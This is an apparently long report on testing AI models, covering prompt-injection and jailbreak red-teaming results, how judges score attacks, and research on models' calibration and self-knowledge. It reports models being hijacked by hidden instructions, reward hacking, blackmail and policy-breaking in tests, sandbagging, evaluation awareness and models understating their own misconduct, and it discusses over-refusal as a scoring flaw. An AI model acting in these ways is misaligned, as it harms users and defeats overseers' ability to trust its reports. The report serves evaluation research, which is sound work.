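Anthropic also used Shade to test models that write software. At first Shade found no successful attacks against the company's latest models. Anthropic and Gray Swan then trained a stronger version by having it attack older models. Without safeguards in place, the stronger version succeeded within 200 attempts in 57.5% of 40 scenarios against Opus 4.8 with thinking, 60% against Opus 4.7 and none against Mythos Preview.

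If "latest models" covers these three, the original Shade had given the same clean result for two models that a better attacker could often hijack and for one that it could not. A clean result from the original version therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1 on whether a better attacker would succeed. Gray Swan trained the stronger version on the same 40 scenarios that Anthropic used for the test, so its success rates may be higher than they would be in unfamiliar scenarios. They still show that the earlier absence of successes reflected the attacker's limits at least as much as the models' strength.

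Something similar happened with models that browse the web. Attacks in Anthropic's earlier automated test almost never succeeded against Opus 4.8. The company then hired professional red-teamers to find new attacks in more complex web environments and selected 129 environments for a new test. With ten attempts in each environment, the attacks succeeded at least once in 62.8% of environments against Opus 4.8 with thinking and no safeguards, and in 3.9% with safeguards.

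Anthropic warns that these attacks may miss weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8, because the red-teamers developed them against Opus 4.7 and the tests on other models reused them. This matters most for the best result in the table. With safeguards and without thinking, Opus 4.8 had no failures in the 129 environments. An exact calculation gives an upper 95% limit of 2.3% on the share of similar environments that would fail. But that limit applies to attacks developed against Opus 4.7, and a real attacker could practise on Opus 4.8 itself.

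Fixed collections of attacks also go out of date. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* describes a competition in March and April 2025, organised by Gray Swan and hosted by the UK AI Security Institute, in which nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attacks on 22 models. The organisers turned the successful attacks into a benchmark called Agent Red Teaming. On a subset of this benchmark, models of the time broke their rules in 20% to 60% of cases after one query, and in nearly all cases after ten.

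By May 2026, attacks from this benchmark had only a 9.6% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts against Opus 4.8 with thinking. This figure is not strictly comparable with the earlier one, because Anthropic reports only attacks hidden in outside material. The models have probably improved, but Anthropic considers the benchmark less informative now because its attacks and scenarios date from earlier models. To learn how much of the fall was real progress, an evaluator would need people to devise new attacks against the new models.

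Anthropic's caution about fixed tests draws on a 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues, *The attacker moves second*, which argues that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences against both prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model ignore its safety training). Earlier, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) compared human attackers with six automated attacks on 240 harmful behaviours. Then-recent defences had cut the success rates of existing automated attacks to nearly 0% on standard benchmarks, but people who could continue the conversation after a refusal could still get past those defences.

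### Persistence and settings

Cisco's *proprietary problems* (2026) compares single prompts with longer conversations on a larger scale, testing 15 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Cisco used roughly 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks across more than 1,400 conversations, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026).

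Attack success rates against Anthropic's Claude models rose from the low single digits on single prompts to between 11% and 16% in conversations. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also started in the low single digits but reached nearly 25%. The rate for Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% to 73%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite showed the opposite pattern, with a relatively high rate on single prompts and the lowest rate of all in conversations, at 7.89%. For more than half of the models, the two rates differed by at least 15 percentage points.

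A buyer who used only the single-prompt scores would therefore rank these models wrongly for resistance to persistent attackers. The order at the top is also uncertain in the conversation scores. If the conversations were evenly divided, each model had about 95 conversations, and several attacks within one conversation are not independent trials. The gap between Nova 2 Lite and the best Claude model could easily be chance, though chance is unlikely to explain the gap between either of them and Gemini 3 Pro.

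A model's settings can affect the result of a test as much as the attacker does. Cisco found that attacks in conversations succeeded 88.30% of the time against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, and 43.47% of the time when the same model reasoned before answering. Reasoning does not always help, however. In Anthropic's tests without safeguards, thinking reduced the share of coding scenarios in which Opus 4.8 failed from 95% to 57.5%, but in the browser test the failure rate was higher with thinking (62.8%) than without it (46.5%). A result for one setting is therefore weak evidence about another that has not been tested.

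### Time to first success

A test that reports only "broken" or "not broken" gives the same result for a model that fails in ten minutes and one that fails after a week. Evaluators can learn more by recording how long skilled attackers work before they first succeed. If the attackers never succeed, their total time is a lower limit, such as "more than 40 hours".

Suppose, with invented figures, that experts need an average of two hours to break a weakly protected model and 40 hours to break a well-protected one, and that their chance of success in each hour stays constant. A first success at the ten-hour mark is then about six times as probable if the model is well protected than if it is weakly protected. A pass-or-fail test would fail the model for that result, even though it is evidence of good protection. If the experts had still not succeeded after ten hours, the evidence would favor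 good protection by more than 100 to 1.

The time one team takes to break a model is a noisy estimate of the average. If the true average is ten hours, a single team's first success will come between 15 minutes and 37 hours in 95% of cases. Several teams starting separately would give a better estimate than one team working for longer. The result also depends on what the team already knows. A team that broke the previous model last month may need only an afternoon to break the new one, even if the new one is better protected, because it can start with attacks that worked before. Evaluators therefore need to report the attackers' experience and access along with the hours.

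### What a bounty adds

In a bounty, a company pays outsiders for successful attacks, which brings in more people and ideas than a single team has. Gray Swan ran a one-week bounty for Anthropic in which expert red-teamers tried to hijack Opus 4.8 and other models in 12 scenarios, without knowing which model they were attacking. Opus 4.8 again ranked between Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, and ahead of comparable models from other companies.

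Hiding the models' identities was a good choice because it stopped participants from concentrating on a famous target. However, each participant could submit at most one successful attack per scenario and model, while Anthropic calculated the success rate over all submitted attempts. The rate therefore probably understates what a participant could do after finding a reliable attack. The comparison between companies is also uneven, because Anthropic's models ran without the extra protections its products have, while the other companies' models ran as sold, with whatever safeguards they included. This would tend to make Anthropic's lead look smaller than it is.

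The 2025 competition gives a rough idea of how often people seeking a bounty would break a vulnerable model. Participants broke all 22 models at least once in every category of attack, and the exact 95% confidence interval for 22 out of 22 starts at 85%. If a model had survived that month unbroken, the likelihood ratio for it being as breakable as the others would have been at most about 0.15, assuming that a robust model always survives. That would lower a 20% prior probability of the model being that breakable to about 4%.

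If fewer people test a model for a week without breaking it, that is much weaker evidence that it can't be broken, because they would miss more of the breakable models. The 2025 estimate also applies only to models about as weak as those of early 2025. A crowd that always broke those models might often fail to break newer ones that are still breakable.

### The same answers, a different judge

All these results depend on someone deciding which attacks succeeded. In the browser test this was easy, because a program could check whether the model had carried out the hidden instruction. It is much harder to decide whether a piece of text is harmful.

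Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, kept the attacks and the models' answers fixed and changed only the judge. They used Garak, an open-source program that sends prompts from many categories of attack to a model and counts the successes. They ran 25 of its categories against three models, with up to 100 prompts per category and three runs, and collected about 23,000 answers. Garak's own judge labelled every answer, in most categories by applying fixed rules such as searching for phrases typical of a refusal. The language model Grok 4.1 labelled the same answers, using general instructions on what counts as a success.

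The two judges disagreed on more than 5% of answers in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of the answers in six. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% in one category to 97% in another, where the reported success rate depended almost entirely on the choice of judge.

To estimate which judge was right, Erez and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.2, label the answers in the 22 disputed categories without seeing the earlier labels. Garak's judge agreed with GPT-5.2 72% of the time, and Grok agreed with it 89% of the time. In a category that tests whether a model will write malicious software, Garak's judge agreed with GPT-5.2 on only 21% of answers. But the fixed rules did better than Grok in four categories, and a majority vote of three language models did slightly worse than Grok alone. Replacing a crude judge with a more sophisticated one usually helps, but testers have to check whether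 it does in each category.

The 89% figure is uncertain because GPT-5.2's own labels can be wrong, and two language models may make the same mistakes, which would inflate their agreement. The first author labelled 200 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. In 10 of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.2 labelled the answer a success and the human labelled it a failure. This is a weak check because the only labeller was also an author, and it is weakest in categories where success is vaguely defined.

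Erez and colleagues also report that success rates can vary by up to 33 percentage points in either direction depending on the judge. They calculated each range by adding and subtracting the share of answers on which two judges, Grok and GPT-5.2, disagreed. This gives the largest possible error. The likely error is smaller because a judge's false alarms and misses partly cancel out in the total, though nobody can tell from the total alone by how much.

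### A different test, a different ranking

Whether Opus 4.8 is safer than Opus 4.7 depends on which of Anthropic's tests is considered. The prompt-injection results in the table are for the models with thinking and without safeguards.

| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses malicious coding requests | 91.2% | 95.1% | Opus 4.8 |
| Refuses malicious tasks on a computer | 89.3% | 81.7% | Opus 4.7 |
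| Hijacked while coding, within 200 attempts | 60.0% | 57.5% | Almost equal |
| Hijacked while using a computer, within 200 attempts | 7.1% | 50.0% | Opus 4.7 |
| Hijacked while browsing, within 10 attempts | 78.3% | 62.8% | Opus 4.8 |

Some of these differences may be noise, and Opus 4.8 had an advantage in the browsing test because the attacks were designed for its predecessor. But an average of the five rows would not be useful to a customer who needs only one of them. A company that wants a model to fill in forms on a computer should care about the fourth row, where the newer model did much worse.

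In a paper of 13 November 2026, Anthropic argued that refusal rates can reward the wrong behaviour. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* gives the company's example of conversations about suicide, where a model that refuses every question would get a perfect score without telling anyone where to find help. Anthropic recommends measuring how often a model refuses harmless requests as well as how often it complies with harmful ones.

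The paper also criticises tests that consist of single prompts, because people usually extract harmful information gradually. Business Standard describes Anthropic's recommended alternative, in which a second model plays the user and responds to the tested model's answers. The tested model fails if any of its answers in the conversation is inappropriate. This is closer to how people behave, but the result depends on the length of the conversation. If each answer had an independent 2% chance of being inappropriate, a model would fail about 10% of five-answer conversations and 33% of 20-answer ones. Two developers who followed Anthropic's advice could therefore publish failure rates that aren't comparable, if their conversations differed in length.

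Independent testing gives developers less freedom to choose favourable tests. In December 2026 Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models from many companies on 17 benchmarks. One of them measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. iAfrica reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this least, at 0.8% over 25 scenarios, followed by models including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 at 4.1%. The rate was 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

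On prompt injection, two other Google models did best. Attackers hijacked Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% of the time. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Google's best and worst results belong to different models, so a customer cannot judge a model by its maker, and the figures do not show that any single model is good on one test and bad on the other.

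The large gaps are informative, but the small ones may not be. With 25 scenarios, a model that cheated every time in one and never in the others would score 4%, so a single scenario could account for the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models. Gemini 4 Argon's 2.3% is a rate for 15 attacks and shouldn't be compared with a rate for 200.

Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It also made the Shade program, ran Anthropic's bounty and organised the 2025 competition, so these results are less independent of one another than they appear. If its testers tend to overlook some kind of attack, all four sets of results may omit it.

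### From success in a test to harm in use

One confirmed success in an adversarial test shows that a failure is possible. The number of attempts or hours of expert work it took indicates roughly how much effort an attacker with the same skills and access would need. Neither figure measures how often the failure occurs in ordinary use, because that also depends on how often people attack.

Anthropic's browser test counts only hidden instructions that the model viewed. With safeguards and thinking, 0.5% of those attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8. If one browsing session in 10,000 contained such an attack, the model would obey a hidden instruction in one session in two million; if one session in 100 did, it would obey one in 20,000. The red-team result is the same in both cases, and only data from real use could show how often such attacks occur.

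Attackers can also reuse attacks that succeed. An attack that took 200 attempts to find may work almost every time after that, or it may have been a fluke that would fail the next 200 times. If it is reliable, anyone can put it on a public web page and reach every model that reads the page. Testers can tell whether an attack is reliable by repeating it many times and reporting how often it works.

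## How well models judge what they know and can do

Self-reports take much less effort than red-teaming, because an evaluator only has to ask the model. Those about knowledge and ability are the easiest to check, because an evaluator can compare the model's stated confidence with its results.

### Ways of asking

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a percentage along with its answer. This works on any model, including commercial ones whose internal calculations outsiders cannot see. Researchers who can see those calculations can also show the model a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and read off the probability it assigns to "true" as the next word. For longer tasks, researchers can also ask the model how likely it is to succeed before it starts.

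In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied Anthropic models of the time. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities that the larger models gave to answers closely matched how often those answers were right, but replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse. On open questions, the models wrote an answer and then judged whether it was true. They judged better when they first saw several of their own answers to the same question.

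Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they would know it. Models trained on trivia could partly tell which arithmetic and coding problems they would get right, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated on these new subjects. The researchers note in a footnote that a model might be learning only how hard a question is for anyone. To check, they compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each predicted its own knowledge somewhat better than the other's, which suggests that some of the skill was self-knowledge.

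### Expected calibration error

The usual score for calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into groups by confidence, often ten groups, and measure the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of all answers in the group) × |share right − average confidence|

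A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of 0. In the invented example below, two models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right.

| Model | Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 100 | 60 (60%) | 0 | 0 |
| B | 95% | 50 | 45 (90%) | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| B | 70% | 50 | 15 (30%) | 0.40 | 0.200 |

Model A has a perfect expected calibration error (ECE) of 0, but its confidence doesn't help identify its 40 wrong answers. Model B is overconfident in both groups and has an ECE of 0.225, but a user who kept only the answers it gave with 95% confidence would have 45 right and 5 wrong.

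Researchers measure this ability to discriminate with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Model A scores 0.5 and model B scores 0.81. Model B assigns 95% confidence to three-quarters of its right answers and one-eighth of its wrong ones, so a 95% rating from it multiplies the odds that an answer is right by six, while model A's 60% leaves the odds unchanged.

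### Reasoning and overconfidence

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested four models that reason before they answer: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and OpenAI's o3-mini. The models were typically overconfident, often stating more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. They were well calibrated on older benchmarks that they mostly got right, and poorly calibrated on harder ones. A model that gave 95% confidence for every answer would show the same pattern, so good calibration on an easy test is weak evidence of self-knowledge. All four models date from December 2024 to February 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

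The paper's abstract also claims that models become "even more overconfident with deeper reasoning". The detailed results are more mixed and come from only two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. On average, deeper reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% and the ECE fell by 5.5%. The claim holds for SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, where accuracy rose only a little and the ECE rose much more. More reasoning probably can't recover a fact that a model never learned, but it can supply more arguments for a wrong answer.

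In one example, a model was asked when Jasper Johns commissioned a "splash piece" from the sculptor Richard Serra. It guessed 1961 from the artists' biographies and stated 75% confidence, but the right answer is 1969. When a new session was given this reasoning and told to find flaws in it, the confidence dropped to 20%. This kind of review improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's worse.

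### Hard and easy questions

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) published their analysis plan, then tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

This average combines overconfidence and underconfidence, which the researchers separated with a new test called LifeEval. Given a person's sex and current age, a model guesses their age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the true probability, so researchers can vary the difficulty without changing the kind of question. On average, the models stated a 34.2% probability of being within one year, when the true figure was 9.6%, and an 80.5% probability of being within 20 years, when it was 92.0%.

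Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people tend to become more overconfident as questions get harder, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. It arises when confidence responds to difficulty less than accuracy does. In an extreme case, Claude Haiku 3's overconfidence rose almost one for one with difficulty, as it would if the model's confidence hardly changed from one question to the next. DeepSeek R1's confidence fell almost as much as its accuracy as questions got harder.

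In this test, the five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six others. This is consistent with the SimpleQA result because LifeEval questions specify how precise the guess must be, whereas an obscure factual question may give no sign that the model lacks the answer. The reasoning models also differed from the others in size and age, so reasoning may not be the cause of their lower ECE.

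Because of the hard-easy effect, the models' overconfidence of nine percentage points depends partly on how hard the questions were. An easier set would have given a lower figure, or even underconfidence. Evaluators testing for dangerous capabilities are often interested in tasks at the limit of a model's abilities, where its self-reports are most likely to be too high.

### The cost of confident errors

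The ECE treats a gap of ten points as equally serious wherever it occurs. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, propose a score based on what happens when people act on a model's confidence. Suppose that a user accepts an answer only if the stated confidence is at least t. Accepting a right answer earns 1, accepting a wrong one loses t / (1 − t), and rejecting an answer earns 0. A cautious user with a threshold of 90% therefore loses 9 by accepting a wrong answer. Averaging over all thresholds between 0 and 1 gives the Behavioral Alignment Score for an answer with confidence c:

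score = c if the answer is right, and c + ln(1 − c) if it is wrong

A wrong answer scores −0.19 at 50% confidence, −1.40 at 90% and −3.62 at 99%, while a right answer scores at most 1. A model that always stated 0% would score 0. If a model's average is negative, users with this spread of thresholds would do better to ignore it.

All 12 models that Wu and colleagues tested had positive scores on multiple-choice medical questions and negative scores on SimpleQA. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral's medium-sized model had nearly the same accuracy (19% and 20%) and ECE (0.681 and 0.688), but Llama scored −2.97 and Mistral −1.26. More of Llama's wrong answers had confidence close to 100%.

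A model's self-assessment also depends on how researchers ask for it. When Llama had to give three candidate answers with a probability for each, its score rose to −0.25, with little change in accuracy. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), which compares other ways of asking, one Llama model overestimated its success on the standard tasks by 25 percentage points when asked about confidence and underestimated it by 12 points when asked about effort. An error rate measured with one wording therefore may not apply to another.

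### Forecasts of success on tasks

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to forecast their success on 1,140 short Python programming tasks. Every model was overconfident, but most predicted which tasks they would solve better than chance. More capable models did not generally forecast better, except within the Claude family.

The researchers then asked ten models for a new estimate after every step of longer software repairs. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

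*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models on 100 harder repairs. A separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, and again after inspecting the finished repair. In another version, the inspecting agent was told to look for bugs first.

| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | Estimate after | Estimate after looking for bugs | AUROC before | AUROC after |
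|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All the estimates were far too high. Seeing the finished work did not help the models tell good repairs from bad ones and may have made them slightly worse at it, although with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair makes the reviewing agent more confident.

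GPT-5.2-Codex is a real example of model A's problem. A standard statistical correction reduced the ECE of the estimates it made after finishing the work from 0.42 to 0.01. But the correction rescales estimates without changing their order, so the AUROC would still be 0.58, with a 95% confidence interval that includes chance. Looking for bugs did not add information either, because it lowered the model's estimates by almost the same amount for good and bad repairs.

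Asking several models would not have solved the problem. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct. A fall in confidence during a task was not a useful warning either. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimated chance of success fell from 58% when a task was a quarter done to 17% when it was three-quarters done, and it fell slightly more on the tasks that succeeded. *Last Step Matters* (2026), a study of agents on long information searches, found that stated confidence became substantially more predictive after an agent's last change of direction, but a supervisor cannot know at the time which change will be the last.

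### Why misjudged ability matters for safety

An overconfident agent takes on work that it cannot finish, and a failed attempt can do damage. Barkan and colleagues simulated this by offering models nine programming contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half. On average, a model that accepted every contract would earn nothing, while one that knew which tasks it could solve would earn 50 cents per contract offered. GPT-4.1 kept accepting almost every contract and made roughly no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and began accepting only about half, which earned it more, although it became no better at telling which tasks it could do.

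The models' choices were broadly rational given their stated estimates, so the losses came from inaccurate estimates. This is some evidence that stated confidence reflects whatever guides a model's decisions. However, *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models that could decline to answer did worse than they would have by following their own stated confidence.

Agents that recognise a task is impossible do not always stop. In *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026), agents recognised what was blocking a task 84.4% of the time, but recognised it and also acted appropriately only 40.6% of the time. Changing the software around the model raised the second rate from a similar baseline of 45.3% to 93.8%, but the researchers measured this on the same tasks they had used to choose the changes. Selecting only for willingness to stop could also make agents fail at possible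 tasks.

Overconfidence can help evaluators notice sandbagging. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a test, estimates that it can solve 90%, and wants to sandbag by scoring 45%. It would deliberately fail half the questions and score only 30%, which might look suspicious. In an earlier post, *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?*, Barkan and colleagues simulated this using models' real forecasts. Claude Opus 4, aiming for GPT-4.1's score, would have scored below much weaker models. The simulation assumes that a sandbagging model would rely on its forecasts without correcting them, and the effect disappears on tests that the model can solve completely.

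Better self-assessment would make agents more useful, but also more dangerous when used maliciously. Barkan and colleagues give the example of an agent carrying out a cyberattack, where a failed step can lead to detection. An agent that knew which steps would fail could avoid them. Evaluators therefore have reason to track this ability as models improve, as they do other abilities that could be misused.

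### Questions without an answer key

These studies can measure error rates because someone can check the answers. A programmer can run tests on a code fix, and a life table gives the probability of dying at a certain age. An evaluator can then work out how accurate a stated 90% is for a particular model, type of task and wording.

Evaluators have no known correct answers against which to check a model's claims about its motives. To test a claim that it would never deceive a user, they would have to observe it in situations where deception would benefit it, and it might act differently if it recognized the evaluation. If training has made the model's answers about its conduct more reassuring, its errors in those answers could also follow a different pattern from its errors in judging its programming ability.

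A model that can predict whether it will succeed at a task may not be able to report its motives accurately, because it can partly judge its chances from how difficult the task looks, and a question about motives offers no such clue. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares models' self-reports with their behaviour on tests of traits such as sycophancy, and found that the most advanced models were not detectably more accurate about themselves than much smaller ones.

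## What models predict about their own conduct

Evaluators can check a model's predictions about its own conduct by measuring that conduct and comparing the two. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar did this for nine kinds of behaviour and found that models' statements about themselves mostly described AI assistants in general, with a bias in the model's favour. Several other studies have found that models do have some self-knowledge. Much of the apparent conflict probably comes from differences in what the researchers asked and what they compared the answers with.

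### Predicted rates against measured rates

Blandfort and Pawar used nine public tests. Some are short and measure behavior such as how often a model lies under pressure or picks a wrong answer because it earns more points. Others give the model a longer task with tools and test whether it will, for example, break an airline's policy for an insistent customer or resort to blackmail. They tested six small and medium-sized models and three of the most advanced (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They ran the three advanced models with and without reasoning, which makes twelve entries.

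Each test covers a range of conditions, such as exam questions on different subjects. For every condition, the researchers measured how often the model showed the behaviour and asked it to predict that rate. They scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates, which is 1 if predicted and measured rates rise and fall exactly in step and 0 if they are unrelated. A model that predicts the same rate for every condition scores 0, because its answers do not help anyone find the riskier conditions.

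Measured rates contain sampling error, so even a perfect forecaster would score below 1. Blandfort and Pawar estimated this upper limit, the noise ceiling, for all 108 model-test combinations. They excluded 15 where the model's behaviour never varied or was too noisy to rank. They chose their question wording using one set of conditions, wrote down what they expected, and then scored the remaining conditions once. Of 13 expectations, nine held as written, one held in part and three did not hold.

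In the sycophancy test, for example, a model answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. Whenever the answer is right, the user insists that a different option is correct, and the researchers record how often the model gives up its right answer in each subject. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B predicted a rate of 0% for every subject, so it scored 0. When the researchers showed it the exact questions and asked for a prediction on each, it scored 0.20. The researchers scored 0.37 by using other models' average rate as the prediction, without asking Llama anything.

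The final test had 23 subjects, so the difference between 0.20 and 0.37 could easily be due to chance. The evidence against self-knowledge comes from the averages over all 93 remaining combinations.

### The generic-agent baseline

Even a high score would not have shown that a model knows itself. Someone who predicts that they will be late more often on snowy days will probably be right, but a stranger could have predicted the same. To separate self-knowledge from general knowledge, Blandfort and Pawar also asked their questions about "capable AI agents in general". If a model knows something particular about itself, its answers about itself should predict its behaviour better than its answers about AI agents in general.

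| Source of the prediction | Correlation with measured rates | Average error, in percentage points | Average bias, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description | 0.04 | 25 | −19 |
| The model about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 | 27 | −7 |
| The model about itself, with the exact test items | 0.24 | 23 | −9 |
| The model about AI agents in general, with the exact items | 0.28 | 24 | −2 |
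| Other models about themselves, with the exact items | 0.35 | 22 | −8 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 | 18 | −1 |

A model's direct answer about itself was almost useless for identifying which situations were riskier. Using the exact test items helped, but the correlation was still only 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in the measured rates. Asking about AI agents in general worked at least as well. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.10 in favour of the generic question to 0.03 in favour of the question about the model itself, so any advantage from asking the model about itself is probably very small.

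The score of 0.35 for other models' answers overstates their advantage, because averaging many answers cancels some individual errors. A fairer comparison matches one model's answers with one model's behaviour. On average, a model's answers fitted its own behaviour only 0.02 better than they fitted another model's.

This would be unsurprising if all models behaved alike. They nearly do on exam accuracy, where only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to one model. But on the airline policy test, about 97% was specific to one model, and models' predictions about themselves scored just 0.11 even with the exact items. That test had only seven conditions. The models also saw only how each episode began, so the low score may partly reflect the difficulty of predicting a long conversation.

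Models also showed no special access to their own behaviour when researchers gave them records of their measured rates on other conditions. Their predictions scored 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst, made better use of the same records and scored 0.28.

The answers may still contain a little self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar found that, after removing everything that other models' behaviour already predicted, self-predictions made with the exact items still had a correlation of 0.12 with the model's behaviour (95% interval 0.05 to 0.20). They caution that a model could achieve this by reading the items well, without any self-knowledge.

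The evidence on whether self-knowledge improves with scale is weaker. On the four tests that allowed a comparison, the most advanced models' direct self-reports scored 0.02 higher than those of smaller models, but the interval runs from −0.12 to 0.17. Across all twelve entries, more capable models tended to report on themselves more accurately, but the correlation of 0.48 could be due to chance. A larger study might find a real improvement.

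The study also ran the models only at low reasoning effort and had no way to detect evaluation awareness. Several advanced models never misbehaved in some of the longer tests, and Blandfort and Pawar could not tell whether the models normally behave this way or were responding to being tested. The tests are public, so models may have seen them in training, but that should have made prediction easier and so does not explain the poor results.

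### Flattering answers

On the six tests where a high rate means misconduct, models predicted rates for themselves that were 15 percentage points lower than those they predicted for AI agents in general (95% interval 11 to 19). With the exact items, the difference was 9 points. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the final results, so it needs confirmation, but they had predicted in advance that models would understate their own rates.

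The wording of the question explains part of the difference. Changing only the subject of the final question, from "you" to a typical AI agent, reduced the share of answers that were exactly 0% from 72% to 49%. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model answers "would you" with a statement of policy and answers the generic question with an estimate of frequency. A model that takes an action a third of the time can reasonably state a policy of not taking it, but 0% is a bad estimate of how often it does.

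More explicit questions made the denials worse. Some models gave varied estimates when the researchers described the reward-hacking test in general terms. When the description said that the behaviour meant picking a wrong answer for points, the average prediction fell from 75% to 0% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and from 44% to 8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. An evaluator who defines the misconduct carefully may therefore get answers that look less honest than one who describes it loosely would get. Slang, anonymity and other ways of making admission easier sometimes stopped the denials, but the few that produced useful predictions worked on only one model each.

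Higher estimates are not always more accurate, though. On reward hacking, models' answers about themselves were on average only 2 points too low, while their answers about AI agents were 31 points too high. On PropensityBench, which tests whether a model under pressure will use a forbidden tool, both were too low, by 42 and 35 points respectively. Asking about AI agents in general removes much of the average bias because the overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out, but the typical error is no smaller than when models are asked about themselves.

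### Introspection on single answers

The best-known evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025), which asked models to predict properties of answers they had not yet given. For example, a model sees a list of countries and predicts the second letter of the country it would add next. If it would add "Togo", the right prediction is "o". The model has to predict without writing out any reasoning.

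Without extra training, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained the models further on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4% on kinds of task that were absent from this training.

A model could have learned to predict its own behaviour from the examples alone, as an outsider would. To test this, the researchers trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o is generally more capable. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour by further training, without giving it new examples of self-prediction, its predictions changed to match. Both results suggest the model was using more than a memorised description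 of itself.

The models' ability to predict their own behaviour did not extend to properties of longer outputs such as stories, and the training did not improve their performance on related tasks that require self-awareness. Blandfort and Pawar also question the comparison with a second model, because that model may have had too few examples to learn the first one's behaviour.

In *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the pattern for a known concept to a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and tested whether the model could report the change. Models sometimes could. Blandfort and Pawar note that the ability was stronger in more capable models, a trend they did not find in their own results. But a model that can report something about its current processing may still be unable to predict how often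 it would deceive people over a thousand conversations.

### Traits instilled by training

Some researchers give a model a known trait and then ask the model about it. A model deliberately trained to have a flaw, so that researchers can test ways of detecting it, is called a model organism. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions about money that never mentioned risk, but in which the right answer was always the riskier option. When they asked the model to describe its attitude to risk in one word, the answer was "bold" 54% of the time, "aggressive" 23% and "reckless" 20%. A version trained on the safer options always answered "cautious", while the original GPT-4o gave a mixture of answers, most often "balanced" and "cautious".

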